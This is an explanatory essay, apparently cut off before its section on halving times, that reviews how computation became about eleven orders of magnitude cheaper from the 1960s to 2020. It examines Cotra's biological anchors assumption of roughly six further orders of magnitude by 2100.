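# Computing became eleven orders of magnitude cheaper from the 1960s to 2020: are six more plausible this century?

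## What is being measured, and why does the price of computation matter to AI forecasts?

The price of computation is what a buyer pays for a given amount of computer arithmetic. It has fallen for as long as electronic computers have existed, and between the 1960s and 2020 it fell by a factor of roughly a hundred billion. Most people experience this decline indirectly, through phones and laptops that do more each year for about the same money. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) pay for computation directly, because training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its answers improve, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic.

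In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report that estimated when the computation needed to train a "transformative" AI system would become affordable. The estimate depended on how cheap computation could eventually get. Cotra assumed that it would become about a million times cheaper and level off by 2100.

### Units

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measure how much work a computer has done, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure how fast it works. Writers often blur the distinction by using "FLOPS" for both.

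An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so six orders of magnitude are a factor of a million. A tenfold gain takes 3.32 doublings, so multiplying a doubling time by 3.32 gives the time for a tenfold gain. Cotra assumes a doubling time of 2.5 years, which means a tenfold gain every 8.3 years, or 0.12 orders of magnitude a year. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI and its hardware, reports that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, which is a doubling every 1.7 years, or 0.17 orders of magnitude a year.

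Small differences in doubling time matter a great deal over decades. Eleven orders of magnitude in sixty years require a doubling about every 1.6 years, while a doubling every 2.5 years gives only seven.

### From the price of a chip to the price of a FLOP

Most datasets record price-performance, the speed of a machine divided by its purchase price (FLOP/s per dollar). Cotra forecasts something else, the total number of operations that a dollar buys over the working life of the hardware (FLOP per dollar). To get from one to the other, multiply by the seconds for which the machine runs and by its utilisation, the share of its peak speed that it achieves on real work:

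FLOP per dollar = price-performance × service life in seconds × utilisation

The price of computation depends on utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. The speed on the data sheet is the peak, which assumes a perfectly balanced workload, but the arithmetic circuits spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Cotra assumed a utilisation of one third.

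The V100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) made by Nvidia, was the reference machine for the 2020 forecast. GPUs were first made for drawing images, but they also suit training AI models because they do many multiplications at once. Open Philanthropy put the V100's price at about $10,000 and its peak speed at up to about 10^14 FLOP/s, which gives a price-performance of about 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. If the chip runs for three years (about 9.5 × 10^7 seconds) at one third of peak speed, it does as much computation as it would in 3.2 × 10^7 seconds at full speed, so each dollar buys about 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP.

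Cotra based her estimate on the price of renting a chip rather than buying one. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes her as assuming about $1 an hour for a V100. At one third of its peak speed, the chip performs 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP in an hour, so a dollar buys about that much computation, a little over a third of what the purchase price implies. The table compares both estimates with the H100, a later Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* gives the H100's price as $30,000 in 2023, and *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on trends in AI training, gives its speed as 10^15 FLOP/s.

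| Chip | Price | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Price-performance (FLOP/s per dollar) | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, bought | $10,000 | 10^14 | 10^10 | 3.2 × 10^17 |
| V100, rented | $1 an hour | 10^14 | not applicable | 1.2 × 10^17 |
| H100, bought in 2023 | $30,000 | 10^15 | 3.3 × 10^10 | 1.1 × 10^18 |

*The purchased chips run for three years; utilisation is one third throughout.*

A chip's purchase price omits much of what a renter pays for. Spread over three years, $10,000 comes to 38 cents an hour. The other 62 cents of the rent must cover the server around the chip, the network that connects it to others, the building, the electricity, the cooling and the hours when nobody rents the machine. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 series of posts on hardware and AI forecasts, points out that rent also includes the cloud company's profit. Epoch AI's prices cover only the card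 or module that holds the chip.

Even the price of the bare chip depends on who buys it. Nvidia sells its chips at a high margin, whereas Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centres and pay their manufacturing partners closer to cost. Epoch AI uses the price that each chip's main owner pays. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e delivered almost six times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100 in late 2025. An outside buyer would probably have had to pay Google more, so the advantage would have been smaller.

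If service life and utilisation stay the same, FLOP per dollar grows exactly as fast as price-performance, and the choice between the two measures affects only the level. But both can change. When new chips stop being much better than old ones, owners have less reason to replace them, and a chip that works for six years instead of three yields twice the FLOP per dollar of hardware cost, even though the chip itself is no better. In 2022, Cotra raised her estimate for 2025 from 4 × 10^17 to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar because of three changes, only the first of which concerned the chip: the newer A100 was two to three times as powerful per dollar as the V100, large companies paid two to three times less than the rent she had used, and utilisation had risen to perhaps one half. Together these multiply to about ten.

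Prices also need to be adjusted for inflation. A dollar in 1965 bought roughly eight times as much as a dollar in 2020, so using constant dollars makes the old machines look more expensive and adds nearly one order of magnitude to the gain since 1965. The effect is slight over short periods. Epoch AI's growth rate of 49% a year since 2023 would be 45% without the adjustment.

The number format is harder to account for. Computers can represent numbers with 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits. Using fewer bits makes each operation less exact but also cheaper, because the circuits are smaller and there is less data to move. AI models can be trained with fairly inexact arithmetic, so designers have moved to shorter formats, and part of the recorded gain in speed comes from this loss of precision. A 2019 analysis by Bergal, tabulated in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, found that the price-performance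 of GPUs doubled every 4.4 years for 32-bit operations, every 3.0 years for 16-bit operations, and every 1.8 years for 16-bit operations on chips that can multiply and add in a single step. Epoch AI's own dataset of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 showed hardly any difference between formats (2.46 years at 32 bits, about 2.3 at 16), and Epoch AI suspects that Bergal's fastest figure rests on too few data points. In its later work, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format, so an 8-bit operation counts for half as much as a 16-bit one. This convention is reasonable, but it understates the gain for users who need only 8 bits.

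### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Moore's law, the usual starting point for discussions of cheaper computing, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are tiny electrical switches, and chips do arithmetic with circuits made of them. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, described a doubling every year in 1965 and lowered the expected pace to every two years in 1975. His original version did involve cost, because he counted the components on a chip at the size where each component was cheapest to make. But the number of transistors on a chip doesn't determine its speed or its price. Designers can use extra transistors for memory or more processing cores, which, as *Transformative AI and Compute* explains, may or may not make a given program faster. A change of design can also raise performance much faster than the transistor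 count, as happened when AI researchers moved from general-purpose processors to GPUs. The price depends on what a factory costs to build and run, and on the seller's profit margin.

Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM set out in 1974, describes how a transistor's power use changes as it shrinks. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to the product of its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), the square of the voltage, and the number of times it switches per second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor *k* and lower the voltage by the same factor. Capacitance falls by *k*, the square of the voltage falls by *k*², and the transistor can switch *k* times as often, so its power falls by *k*². Its area also falls by *k*², so a chip of the same size holds *k*² times as many transistors, each *k* times faster, and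 runs no hotter than before.

The rule failed in the mid-2000s because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage without too much current leaking through transistors that were switched off. Clock speeds stopped climbing, and manufacturers began putting several processing cores on one chip instead. Performance per watt probably doubled every 1.5 years from 1945 to 2000, but by 2015 the doubling time appeared to be 2.5 years, according to *Hardware and AI Timelines* by AI Impacts, a research project that gathers historical data relevant to AI forecasts.

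Dennard scaling affects the price of computation only through the cost of electricity and the heat that limits how fast a chip can run. Price-performance can improve without it, and did. Epoch AI found that GPU price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, in a period almost entirely after Dennard scaling had ended. This was still slower than the two-year doubling of Moore's law.

### The biological anchors report

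Cotra's report compares the computation needed to train a transformative AI system with the computation that somebody could afford. Karnofsky's plain-language summary, *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), defines transformative AI as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". Nobody knows how much computation training such a system would take, so Cotra based six estimates on comparisons with biology, the "anchors" in the report's title. One starts from the computation that a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, and another from all the computation that animal nervous systems have performed over the course of evolution. Others combine the size of the brain with assumptions about how long an AI system must work at a task before it gets feedback on whether it has succeeded. The central values range from about 10^28 to about 10^41 FLOP, assuming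 the methods of 2020. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of that year, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Cotra weighted the estimates and combined them into one probability distribution.

On the other side stands what a developer can afford in a given year:

effective computation affordable = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic progress

Spending is the most that anyone would pay for a single training run. Cotra set it at $1 billion in 2025 and let it grow until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. At 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Algorithmic progress reduces the number of operations needed to achieve the same result. Cotra assumed that it would halve this number every two to three and a half years, up to a limit. Because the three factors multiply, a tenfold fall in the price of a FLOP raises the total as much as a tenfold rise in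 spending. The probability that the computation for transformative AI is affordable in a given year is the share of the distribution of required computation that lies below the amount affordable that year.

Karnofsky gives the results as a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Cotra's own median was 2050 until she moved it to 2040 in 2022. Those dates now look too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, traces most of the error to algorithmic progress, which ran at about 200% a year when Cotra had expected about 30%. It finds that her assumptions about spending and the price of computation have been fairly close so far.

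That verdict covers the first few years of a forecast that runs to 2100. Cotra presented the whole report as a draft, and in the post announcing it, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described its numerical estimates as "very much in flux". As Hadshar quotes her, she considered the hardware prices "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all her numbers, and she thought the forecast was "substantially more murky" beyond about 2040.

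The claim under test is that computation, which had become about eleven orders of magnitude cheaper by 2020, can become about six orders cheaper again by 2100, and no cheaper than that. Cotra chose six as roughly half of what the industry had achieved since the 1960s. Estimates of that past gain depend on the unit. AI Impacts reports a tenfold improvement about every 5 years in data that count simple instructions, and every 7.7 years in data that count FLOP/s. Over sixty years, those rates give about twelve and eight orders of magnitude. In the model, FLOP per dollar follows a logistic curve, growing exponentially at first and then flattening as it nears a ceiling of 10^24. Six orders of magnitude are about twenty doublings, which would take fifty years at 2.5 years each, so the ceiling would slow growth well before the end of the century.

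## How much cheaper did computing become between the 1960s and 2020, and why?

By most measures, computing became ten to twelve orders of magnitude cheaper between the early 1960s and 2020, so eleven is a fair round figure, though one careful series implies only eight. The total depends mainly on what one counts as a unit of computation and which machines one compares, and much less on errors in the prices of particular computers. Prices fell slowly around 1980, extremely fast in the 1990s, and slowly again after about 2005. More than half of the gain came from changes that the industry can hardly repeat.

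### The long-run records

A computer from 1961 and a graphics card from 2020 never ran the same program, so anyone who compares them needs a unit of work that fits both. The oldest choice is the instruction, a single order to the processor, such as adding two numbers. Engineers quote speeds in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. But one machine's instruction may do more than another's, so Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, rated computers by the amount of information they process. Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, sets out the formula:

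speed = (6 + log₂ of memory size + word length) ÷ ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8)

The first bracket is roughly the number of bits that one instruction processes (the word length is how many bits the machine handles at once). The second is the average time per instruction in a program with seven additions for every multiplication. For example, a machine with 32-bit words and 640 bits of memory that adds in one microsecond and multiplies in five processes about 47 bits every 1.5 microseconds, which counts as one MIPS. The formula needs only four facts about a machine, which are available for almost every computer since 1940, but it ignores everything else that makes a computer useful.

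In *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, Moravec (1998) plotted MIPS per $1,000 for 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. This measure rose a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold from 1940 to 1980. According to Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, power doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every year by the late 1990s. These rates give about 24 doublings between 1960 and 1997, or seven orders of magnitude. If power had kept doubling every year until 2020, the total would have reached fourteen orders of magnitude, but that pace did not last. Katja Grace (2015) of AI Impacts quotes Moravec as saying in 2009 that cost reductions had "abated" since 1990.

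William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, reused much of Moravec's data. His 2001 paper covers 107 devices and finds that performance grew by 55% a year between 1940 and 2001, or tenfold every 5.3 years. The published version, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), covers 253 devices and adds data from US Army manuals, Kenneth Knight's studies of computers in the 1960s, and John McCallum's list of processor speeds and prices. The paper's unit of performance is the speed of a person with pencil and paper, who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in eighty.

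Nordhaus also measures cost differently from the others. The 2007 article uses the yearly cost of owning and running a machine rather than its purchase price. This cost includes 10% interest, 10% depreciation and an allowance for operating costs, and is spread over 2,000 hours of use. The resulting measure is closer to FLOP per dollar than a simple price list is.

No single test covers the whole period, so Nordhaus linked several: addition speed for the early calculators, Knight's formula for computers up to about 1975, and suites of test programs after that. Small errors at each link could have added up to a large one. To check for this, Nordhaus had a colleague time 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a personal computer. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person in this direct test, compared with 410 billion times as fast by the linked tests. The linking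 therefore seems sound, at least for plain arithmetic.

Nordhaus's rates of decline from 1960 to 2006 add up to a fall of 9.6 orders of magnitude in the cost of computing, or a tenfold fall every 4.8 years.

Koh and Magee published another collection in 2006. Farmer, Gonzales and colleagues describe it as covering the storage, transmission and processing of information, mostly from the nineteenth century on. They reject a steady exponential for all six of the trends they test in it, so a single doubling time for the whole record is only an average. Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, extended Koh and Magee's figures for MIPS per dollar with prices from hardware websites and adjusted them for inflation. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) calculates from their data that MIPS per dollar rose by 14.2 orders of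 magnitude from 1940 to 2014, or one every 5.2 years.

Fewer people have tracked floating-point operations over such a long period. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom did so in a 2008 study of what it would take to emulate a human brain on a computer. According to AI Impacts, they used McCallum's list and found that MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, while FLOP/s per dollar grew tenfold only every 7.7 years. They took the floating-point speeds from LINPACK, a test program that solves large systems of linear equations.

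Wikipedia has kept a list of the cheapest known ways to buy one GFLOPS, or a billion FLOP/s. AI Impacts' *Wikipedia history of GFLOPS costs* (2015) reproduces the November 2017 version. In 2013 dollars, the listed cost falls from $145.5 billion in 1961 to three cents in October 2017, or 12.7 orders of magnitude in 56 years. The list has only two entries before 1997 and mixes measured speeds with theoretical peaks. AI Impacts checked a few entries and had trouble verifying at least one.

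| Series | Unit | Period | Years per tenfold gain | Orders of magnitude in 60 years at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus (2001) | MIPS, or equivalent | 1940–2001 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Nordhaus (2007) | Cost of standard calculations | 1960–2006 | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | MIPS per dollar | 1940–2014 | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | MIPS per dollar | 1940s–2000s | 5.6 | 10.7 |
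| Sandberg and Bostrom | FLOP/s per dollar | 1940s–2000s | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Wikipedia's list | Cost of one GFLOPS | 1961–2017 | 4.4 | 13.6 |

The instruction-based series share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Moravec's list supplied much of the data for Nordhaus's first paper and for Koh and Magee, and therefore for Muehlhauser and Rieber. McCallum's list supplied the data for Sandberg and Bostrom and much of the data for Nordhaus's second paper. So the table contains perhaps two independent records of the instruction count, plus Wikipedia's haphazard list.

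### Testing the figure of eleven

Eleven orders of magnitude in 60 years is 36.5 doublings, or one every 1.6 years, close to the pace of the instruction-based series. Sandberg and Bostrom's floating-point series, which uses the same unit as Cotra, shows much slower progress.

The 95% interval for that series is wide, at 6.5 to 9.2 years per tenfold gain, which implies a gain of 6.5 to 9.2 orders of magnitude over 60 years. Sandberg and Bostrom also compared the two units directly and found that FLOP/s rise as MIPS to the power of 0.89. By that relation, 10.7 orders of magnitude in MIPS should correspond to about 9.5 in FLOP/s, rather than the 7.8 implied by their FLOP/s trend. Part of the gap between the two trends may therefore come from the choice of machines. Their data also stop before GPUs became a common way to buy floating-point arithmetic.

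A single pair of machines gives another check. In 1961 IBM delivered the 7030, known as Stretch, which remained the fastest computer in the world until 1964. It cost $7.78 million and performed one floating-point multiplication every 2.4 microseconds, or about 417,000 a second. Consumer prices rose about 8.7-fold between 1961 and 2020, so in 2020 dollars the machine cost about $67 million:

417,000 FLOP/s ÷ $67,000,000 = 0.0062 FLOP/s per dollar

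The V100, the GPU used in Cotra's 2020 forecast, offered about 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar, 1.6 × 10^12 times as much as 59 years earlier. That is an increase of 12.2 orders of magnitude, or a doubling every 1.5 years.

However, Stretch worked with 64-bit numbers, while the V100 reaches its peak speed only with 16-bit ones. The last machine on Wikipedia's list, a home-built computer with three gaming cards that cost $2,050 in October 2017, allows a fairer comparison because the list gives its speed in three formats. It computes more cheaply than Stretch by 12.7 orders of magnitude at 16 bits, 12.5 at 32 bits and 11.3 at 64 bits. The 64-bit figure somewhat understates the technology of the time, because manufacturers give gaming cards little circuitry for 64-bit arithmetic. Computing at Stretch's precision thus became a little over eleven orders of magnitude cheaper between 1961 and 2017, and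 accepting lower precision added about one more.

Stretch seems to have been good value for its day, which makes it a fair starting point. If one rates it at 1.2 MIPS and applies Nordhaus's rule for the cost of capital, a million units of its computation cost less than one cent in 2006 dollars, before operating costs. The median for computers of the 1960s was 3.4 cents. This check matters because supercomputers can be poor value. Nordhaus calculated that a standard IBM supercomputer of 2002 cost about 34 times as much per unit of performance as a Dell personal computer of 2004. A penalty of that size in 1961 would have inflated the gain by one and a half orders of magnitude.

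The decline can also be estimated from trends instead of the single pair. Nordhaus's series gives 9.6 orders of magnitude from 1960 to 2006. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends the approach to 2022 for CPUs (central processing units, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers). Its rates add another 0.9 by 2020, for a total of 10.5. A buyer in 2020 could also switch from CPUs to GPUs. In 2017, AI Impacts estimated that the cheapest CPUs it looked at cost about 71 cents per GFLOPS, and Wikipedia's list had a GPU system at six cents. The comparison is loose because it sets a measured speed against a theoretical one, but it suggests that switching made computing about one order of magnitude cheaper, which brings the total to about 11.5.

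These figures each treat electricity differently. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* includes it explicitly. The post estimates the cost of 10^26 FLOP on ENIAC, the US Army's computer of 1946, and on Titan, the largest supercomputer of 2012. It adds each machine's lifetime electricity cost to its construction cost, and assumes that Titan ran at a quarter of its peak speed. In 2026 dollars, the cost falls from about $9 × 10^21 to $12 billion. (The post calls this a 719 trillion-fold reduction, but the two costs differ by a factor of roughly 700 billion.) Total FLOP per dollar therefore rose by 11.9 orders of magnitude in 66 years, equivalent to 10.8 in sixty. Electricity made up about a third of ENIAC's lifetime cost and a quarter of Titan's, so including it hardly changes the trend.

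Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of eight orders of magnitude is therefore the outlier, and the other methods give between ten and a half and twelve and a half. Where an estimate falls in that range depends mostly on the number format and on whether the buyer switches to a different kind of chip.

Nordhaus's article also gives a reason to think that such figures slightly understate the fall in the price of computation itself. A computer of 1965 did little except compute, whereas a personal computer of 2005 also came with a disk drive, ports and pre-installed software. In late 2005 Intel's Pentium 4 processor cost $218, and the Dell computer built around it cost $809. If only a quarter of the modern price is for computation, the price of computation fell by a further factor of four, or 0.6 orders of magnitude. This correction applies to series based on the prices of whole computers, such as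 Nordhaus's, but not to those based on the prices of bare chips.

### The slowdown before 2020

The rate at which computing became cheaper varied widely around the sixty-year average. The table below shows how long the price took to fall tenfold, calculated from Nordhaus's rates for each decade and Coyle and Hampton's for later years.

| Period | Hardware | Years per tenfold fall in price |
|---|---|---|
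| 1955–1965 | Computers | 5.4 |
| 1965–1975 | Computers | 6.3 |
| 1975–1985 | Computers | 10.7 |
| 1985–1995 | Computers | 3.1 |
| 1995–2006 | Computers | 3.8 |
| 2005–2015 | CPUs | 11 |
| 2006–2015 | GPUs | 7 |
| 2015–2022 | CPUs | about 70 |
| 2015–2021 | GPUs | 12 |

AI Impacts noticed the slowdown while it was happening. A decade of slow progress is hard to see in a long-run series because the individual points are so uncertain. Grace (2017) remarks that a chart covering ten or fifteen orders of magnitude is still useful if each point is accurate only to within three orders of magnitude, but errors that large could hide half an order of magnitude of recent progress. Recent trends need better data, and Grace found the available prices and speeds to be "a real mess".

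AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) used two records. The first consisted of launch prices and theoretical 32-bit speeds, mostly from Wikipedia, for Nvidia and AMD GPUs and Intel's Xeon Phi processors. The best available price-performance had improved by between half an order of magnitude in eight years and a full order in ten, which gives the estimate of a tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years. The second record came from Passmark, a website that publishes test results and prices. AI Impacts collected archived copies of Passmark's page of best-value GPUs and tracked the 95th percentile of the top fifty, because the highest scores looked like errors. On this measure, performance per dollar doubled every 3.7 years, or rose tenfold every 12. Over the previous quarter-century, a tenfold gain had taken about four years.

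Epoch AI found that the price-performance of GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 doubled every 2.46 years, or rose tenfold every 8.2 years. This is much faster than AI Impacts' estimate, but the two groups measured different things. AI Impacts followed the best value on the market, while Epoch AI fitted a line through every GPU in its dataset. Epoch AI also fitted a line to the 57 GPUs that had the highest price-performance in the month of their release. Their price-performance doubled every 2.95 years, or rose tenfold every 9.8 years, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 11.7 years that overlaps with the lower end of AI Impacts' range. The average improved faster than the frontier because ordinary GPUs were catching up with the best ones. Moravec had seen a similar narrowing among the computers of the 1990s and attributed it to competition, which drove poor performers off the market.

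The estimated rate also depends on the period measured. Coyle and Hampton split Epoch AI's data at 2015 and found a tenfold gain every 7 years before then and every 12 years after. AI Impacts' data, which run from about 2011 to 2017, miss the fast early years. The period does not fully explain the difference between the estimates, since AI Impacts saw no sign of slowing between 2011 and 2017, and the confidence intervals around Coyle and Hampton's two rates nearly touch. In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, Cotra put the doubling time from about 2008 to 2018 at three to four years, close to AI Impacts' estimate. Her forecast's assumption of 2.5 years therefore already allowed for some recovery.

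Epoch AI found a faster trend, a doubling every 2.07 years, among 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train AI models. It rightly gives this trend less weight than the one for all GPUs, because the interval is wide, from 1.5 to 3.1 years. Laboratories with growing budgets may also have bought better chips over time, which would steepen the trend even if hardware improved no faster.

The slowdown was severe for CPUs, though its size depends on the test. Coyle and Hampton used results from SPEC, an industry body whose tests time real applications. Some of its tests measure how fast a computer finishes one task, and others measure how many tasks it completes in a given time. Between 2015 and 2022, the cost of computation fell tenfold every 20 to 24 years on the tests of many tasks, but rose on the test of a single floating-point task. The table's figure of 70 years averages all four of their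 measures. Having many cores helps a processor much more when a job splits into independent pieces than when each step has to wait for the one before.

The choice of test also explains why estimates for 2000 to 2014 differ so much. In Muehlhauser and Rieber's data, MIPS per dollar rose by 3.5 orders of magnitude over those years, while Coyle and Hampton's rates for CPUs imply a rise of only about 1.8. MIPS figures count every core of a chip at full capacity, even when a real program leaves some idle. This is a good reason to be wary of MIPS after about 2005, and of any long-run average that relies on them up to 2014.

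The slow years before 2020 had a precedent. Between 1975 and 1985 the price of computation fell at a rate of tenfold every 10.7 years, about as slowly as AI Impacts found for 2011 to 2017, and the fastest decade on record followed. Nordhaus could not identify the cause of the earlier slowdown, but the recovery coincided with the spread of personal computers built around microprocessors, which are complete processors on single chips. This suggests that ten slow years need not mean progress has ended. However, the recovery drew on faster clocks and cheaper machines, and both trends had largely ended by 2006.

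### What made computing cheaper

Nordhaus's article gives the median machine of each period, and from those medians one can work out how much of the fall in price came from each kind of improvement. The cost of a unit of computation equals the cost of running the machine for an hour, divided by the number of clock cycles in that hour and by the computation done in each cycle. (A processor works in step with an internal clock, and a cycle is one tick.)

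| | 1960s | 2000–2006 | Gain in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles per second | 1 million | 1.8 billion | 3.3 |
| Units of computation per cycle | 2.9 | 470 | 2.2 |
| Cost of an hour's use (2006 dollars) | $355 | $0.41 | 2.9 |
| Cost of a million units (2006 dollars) | 3.4 × 10^-2 | 1.4 × 10^-10 | 8.4 |

*Calculated from the medians for each period, which do not all belong to the same machine, so the split is approximate.*

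Smaller transistors contributed to all three gains. They switch faster, and more of them fit on a chip. A chip that holds a whole processor replaces cabinets full of separate parts. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* reports that Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. That is an increase of 4.3 orders of magnitude in 29 years, or a doubling about every two years, as Moore had predicted.

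Moore's law cannot explain the whole decline in the cost of computing. Nordhaus points out that computing was already getting cheaper rapidly before Moore made his observation in 1965, as engineers moved from relays to vacuum tubes and then to transistors. Between 1982 and 2001, computer performance also grew about 18% a year faster than the transistor count would have predicted. Faster clocks are the obvious explanation, since a chip with twice as many transistors, each switching faster, can do more than twice the work.

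Faster clock speeds contributed 3.3 orders of magnitude, the most of the three factors. These gains depended on Dennard scaling and ended when that rule failed. Muehlhauser and Rieber date the break to 2004 and note that the industry's official 2002 roadmap had projected rising clock speeds until 2016. Chips still run at a few billion cycles a second, much as they did in 2004. Another thousandfold rise in clock speed would require transistors that use far less energy per switch, or a different kind of device.

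Cheaper machines contributed 2.9 of the eleven orders of magnitude. IBM sold only nine Stretch computers, so each sale had to cover a large share of the design cost. Manufacturers of personal computers spread the cost of designing one chip over millions of customers, and that chip replaced thousands of parts that workers had once wired together by hand. The cost of an hour's use fell from hundreds of dollars to less than a dollar. This could hardly happen again on the same scale, because a processor that sells for $218 cannot become another 850 times cheaper while its maker still has to fabricate, package and test it. AI chips have become more expensive, selling for $10,000 or more. Competition could reduce the profit in that price, but even eliminating it would lower costs by only a small fraction of what mass production did.

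Most later progress had to come from doing more computation per cycle. Designers used extra transistors for wider words, for memory close to the processor, and for circuits that carry out several instructions at once. After 2005 they added whole cores. These improvements can continue as long as manufacturers can fit more transistors on a chip at an acceptable cost and supply them with power and data, but progress from this source alone is slower. Coyle and Hampton find that CPU performance has grown more slowly than Moore's law in every period since 2000, whereas Nordhaus found that it grew faster than Moore's law in the two decades before.

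GPUs make far better use of the same transistors on tasks that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. A CPU uses much of its area to select the next instructions and to fetch data before a program needs it. A GPU can share one set of control circuits among many arithmetic units. Researchers began to use GPUs widely for machine learning around 2010. In the rough comparison of 2017 prices, GPUs had an advantage over CPUs of about one order of magnitude. Buyers get this gain only once, when they switch from CPUs to GPUs.

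More specialised circuits extend the same idea. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and the matrix units in Nvidia's recent GPUs do little except multiply tables of numbers, which is most of the work in training an AI model. Each step removes circuitry that the task does not need, leaving less to remove next time. Shorter number formats have a similar limit, because a format can go from 32 bits to 16, 8 and 4 but not much further. A new method of training AI could allow another round of specialisation if it needed arithmetic that present chips handle badly. Chips built for one method also risk becoming obsolete when researchers adopt another.

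Faster clocks, cheaper machines and the switch to GPUs together account for about seven of the eleven or twelve orders of magnitude. The remaining four or five came from doing more work in each cycle, mainly with more transistors. Manufacturers can more plausibly repeat this gain than the others.

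## How was the figure of six more orders of magnitude chosen?

Cotra set the ceiling with a rule of thumb. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, she forecast that FLOP per dollar would level off by 2100, after gaining half as many orders of magnitude as it did between the 1960s and the 2020s. Six is half of twelve, and twelve is near the top of the range that the historical records support for the earlier gain. Cotra also estimated, factor by factor, that silicon chips could make computation 144 times cheaper over about twenty years, a little over two orders of magnitude. The other four orders of magnitude depend on the rule of thumb and on the prospect of new kinds of hardware.

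### The logistic curve

Three numbers determine the price of computation in Cotra's model. A dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, the price of a FLOP at first halves every 2.5 years, and a dollar never buys more than 10^24 FLOP. A logistic curve connects them. Biologists use this S-shaped curve for populations that multiply freely until they run short of food. Its standard form is:

F(t) = M ÷ (1 + (M ÷ F₀ − 1) × 2^(−t ÷ h))

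F(t) is FLOP per dollar *t* years after 2025, F₀ is the starting value, M is the maximum and *h* is the initial halving time. The growth rate equals the initial rate multiplied by (1 − F ÷ M). While FLOP per dollar is a tiny fraction of the maximum, it doubles almost exactly every 2.5 years. When it reaches half the maximum, the growth rate is half the initial rate.

"Six" is a rounded figure. The increase from 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2025 to the ceiling of 10^24 is a factor of 2.5 million, or 6.4 orders of magnitude. The increase from 2020 is seven orders, because a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP that year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a summary of Cotra's work. Two doublings in five years would account for the fourfold difference between the 2020 and 2025 values. A ceiling exactly six orders above the 2020 level would be 10^23, which Cotra's curve passes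 around 2070. The extra factor of ten would take about eight years at her initial rate of progress.

| Year | FLOP per dollar without a ceiling | FLOP per dollar in the logistic model | Growth rate as a share of the initial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.0 × 10^17 | 4.0 × 10^17 | 100% |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10^19 | 2.6 × 10^19 | 100% |
| 2050 | 4.1 × 10^20 | 4.1 × 10^20 | 100% |
| 2060 | 6.6 × 10^21 | 6.5 × 10^21 | 99% |
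| 2070 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 9.5 × 10^22 | 91% |
| 2078 | 9.6 × 10^23 | 4.9 × 10^23 | 51% |
| 2090 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 9.6 × 10^23 | 4% |
| 2100 | 4.3 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 0.2% |

Without a ceiling, FLOP per dollar would reach 10^24 in 2078, after 53 years and 21.3 doublings. By 2100 it would have doubled 30 times in total, a gain of nine orders of magnitude. The ceiling therefore lowers the forecast for 2100 by 2.6 orders of magnitude, but it lowers the forecast for any year before 2061 by less than 1%.

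The curve bends late and sharply, but an industry that runs into diminishing returns might slow down much earlier, with each doubling taking a little longer than the last. The timing of the slowdown can matter as much as the ceiling. If the growth rate fell in proportion to the number of orders of magnitude still to go, with the same starting value, initial halving time and ceiling, FLOP per dollar would rise by 2.4 orders of magnitude by 2050 instead of 3.0, and by 4.8 orders by 2100 instead of 6.4.

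### The halving time

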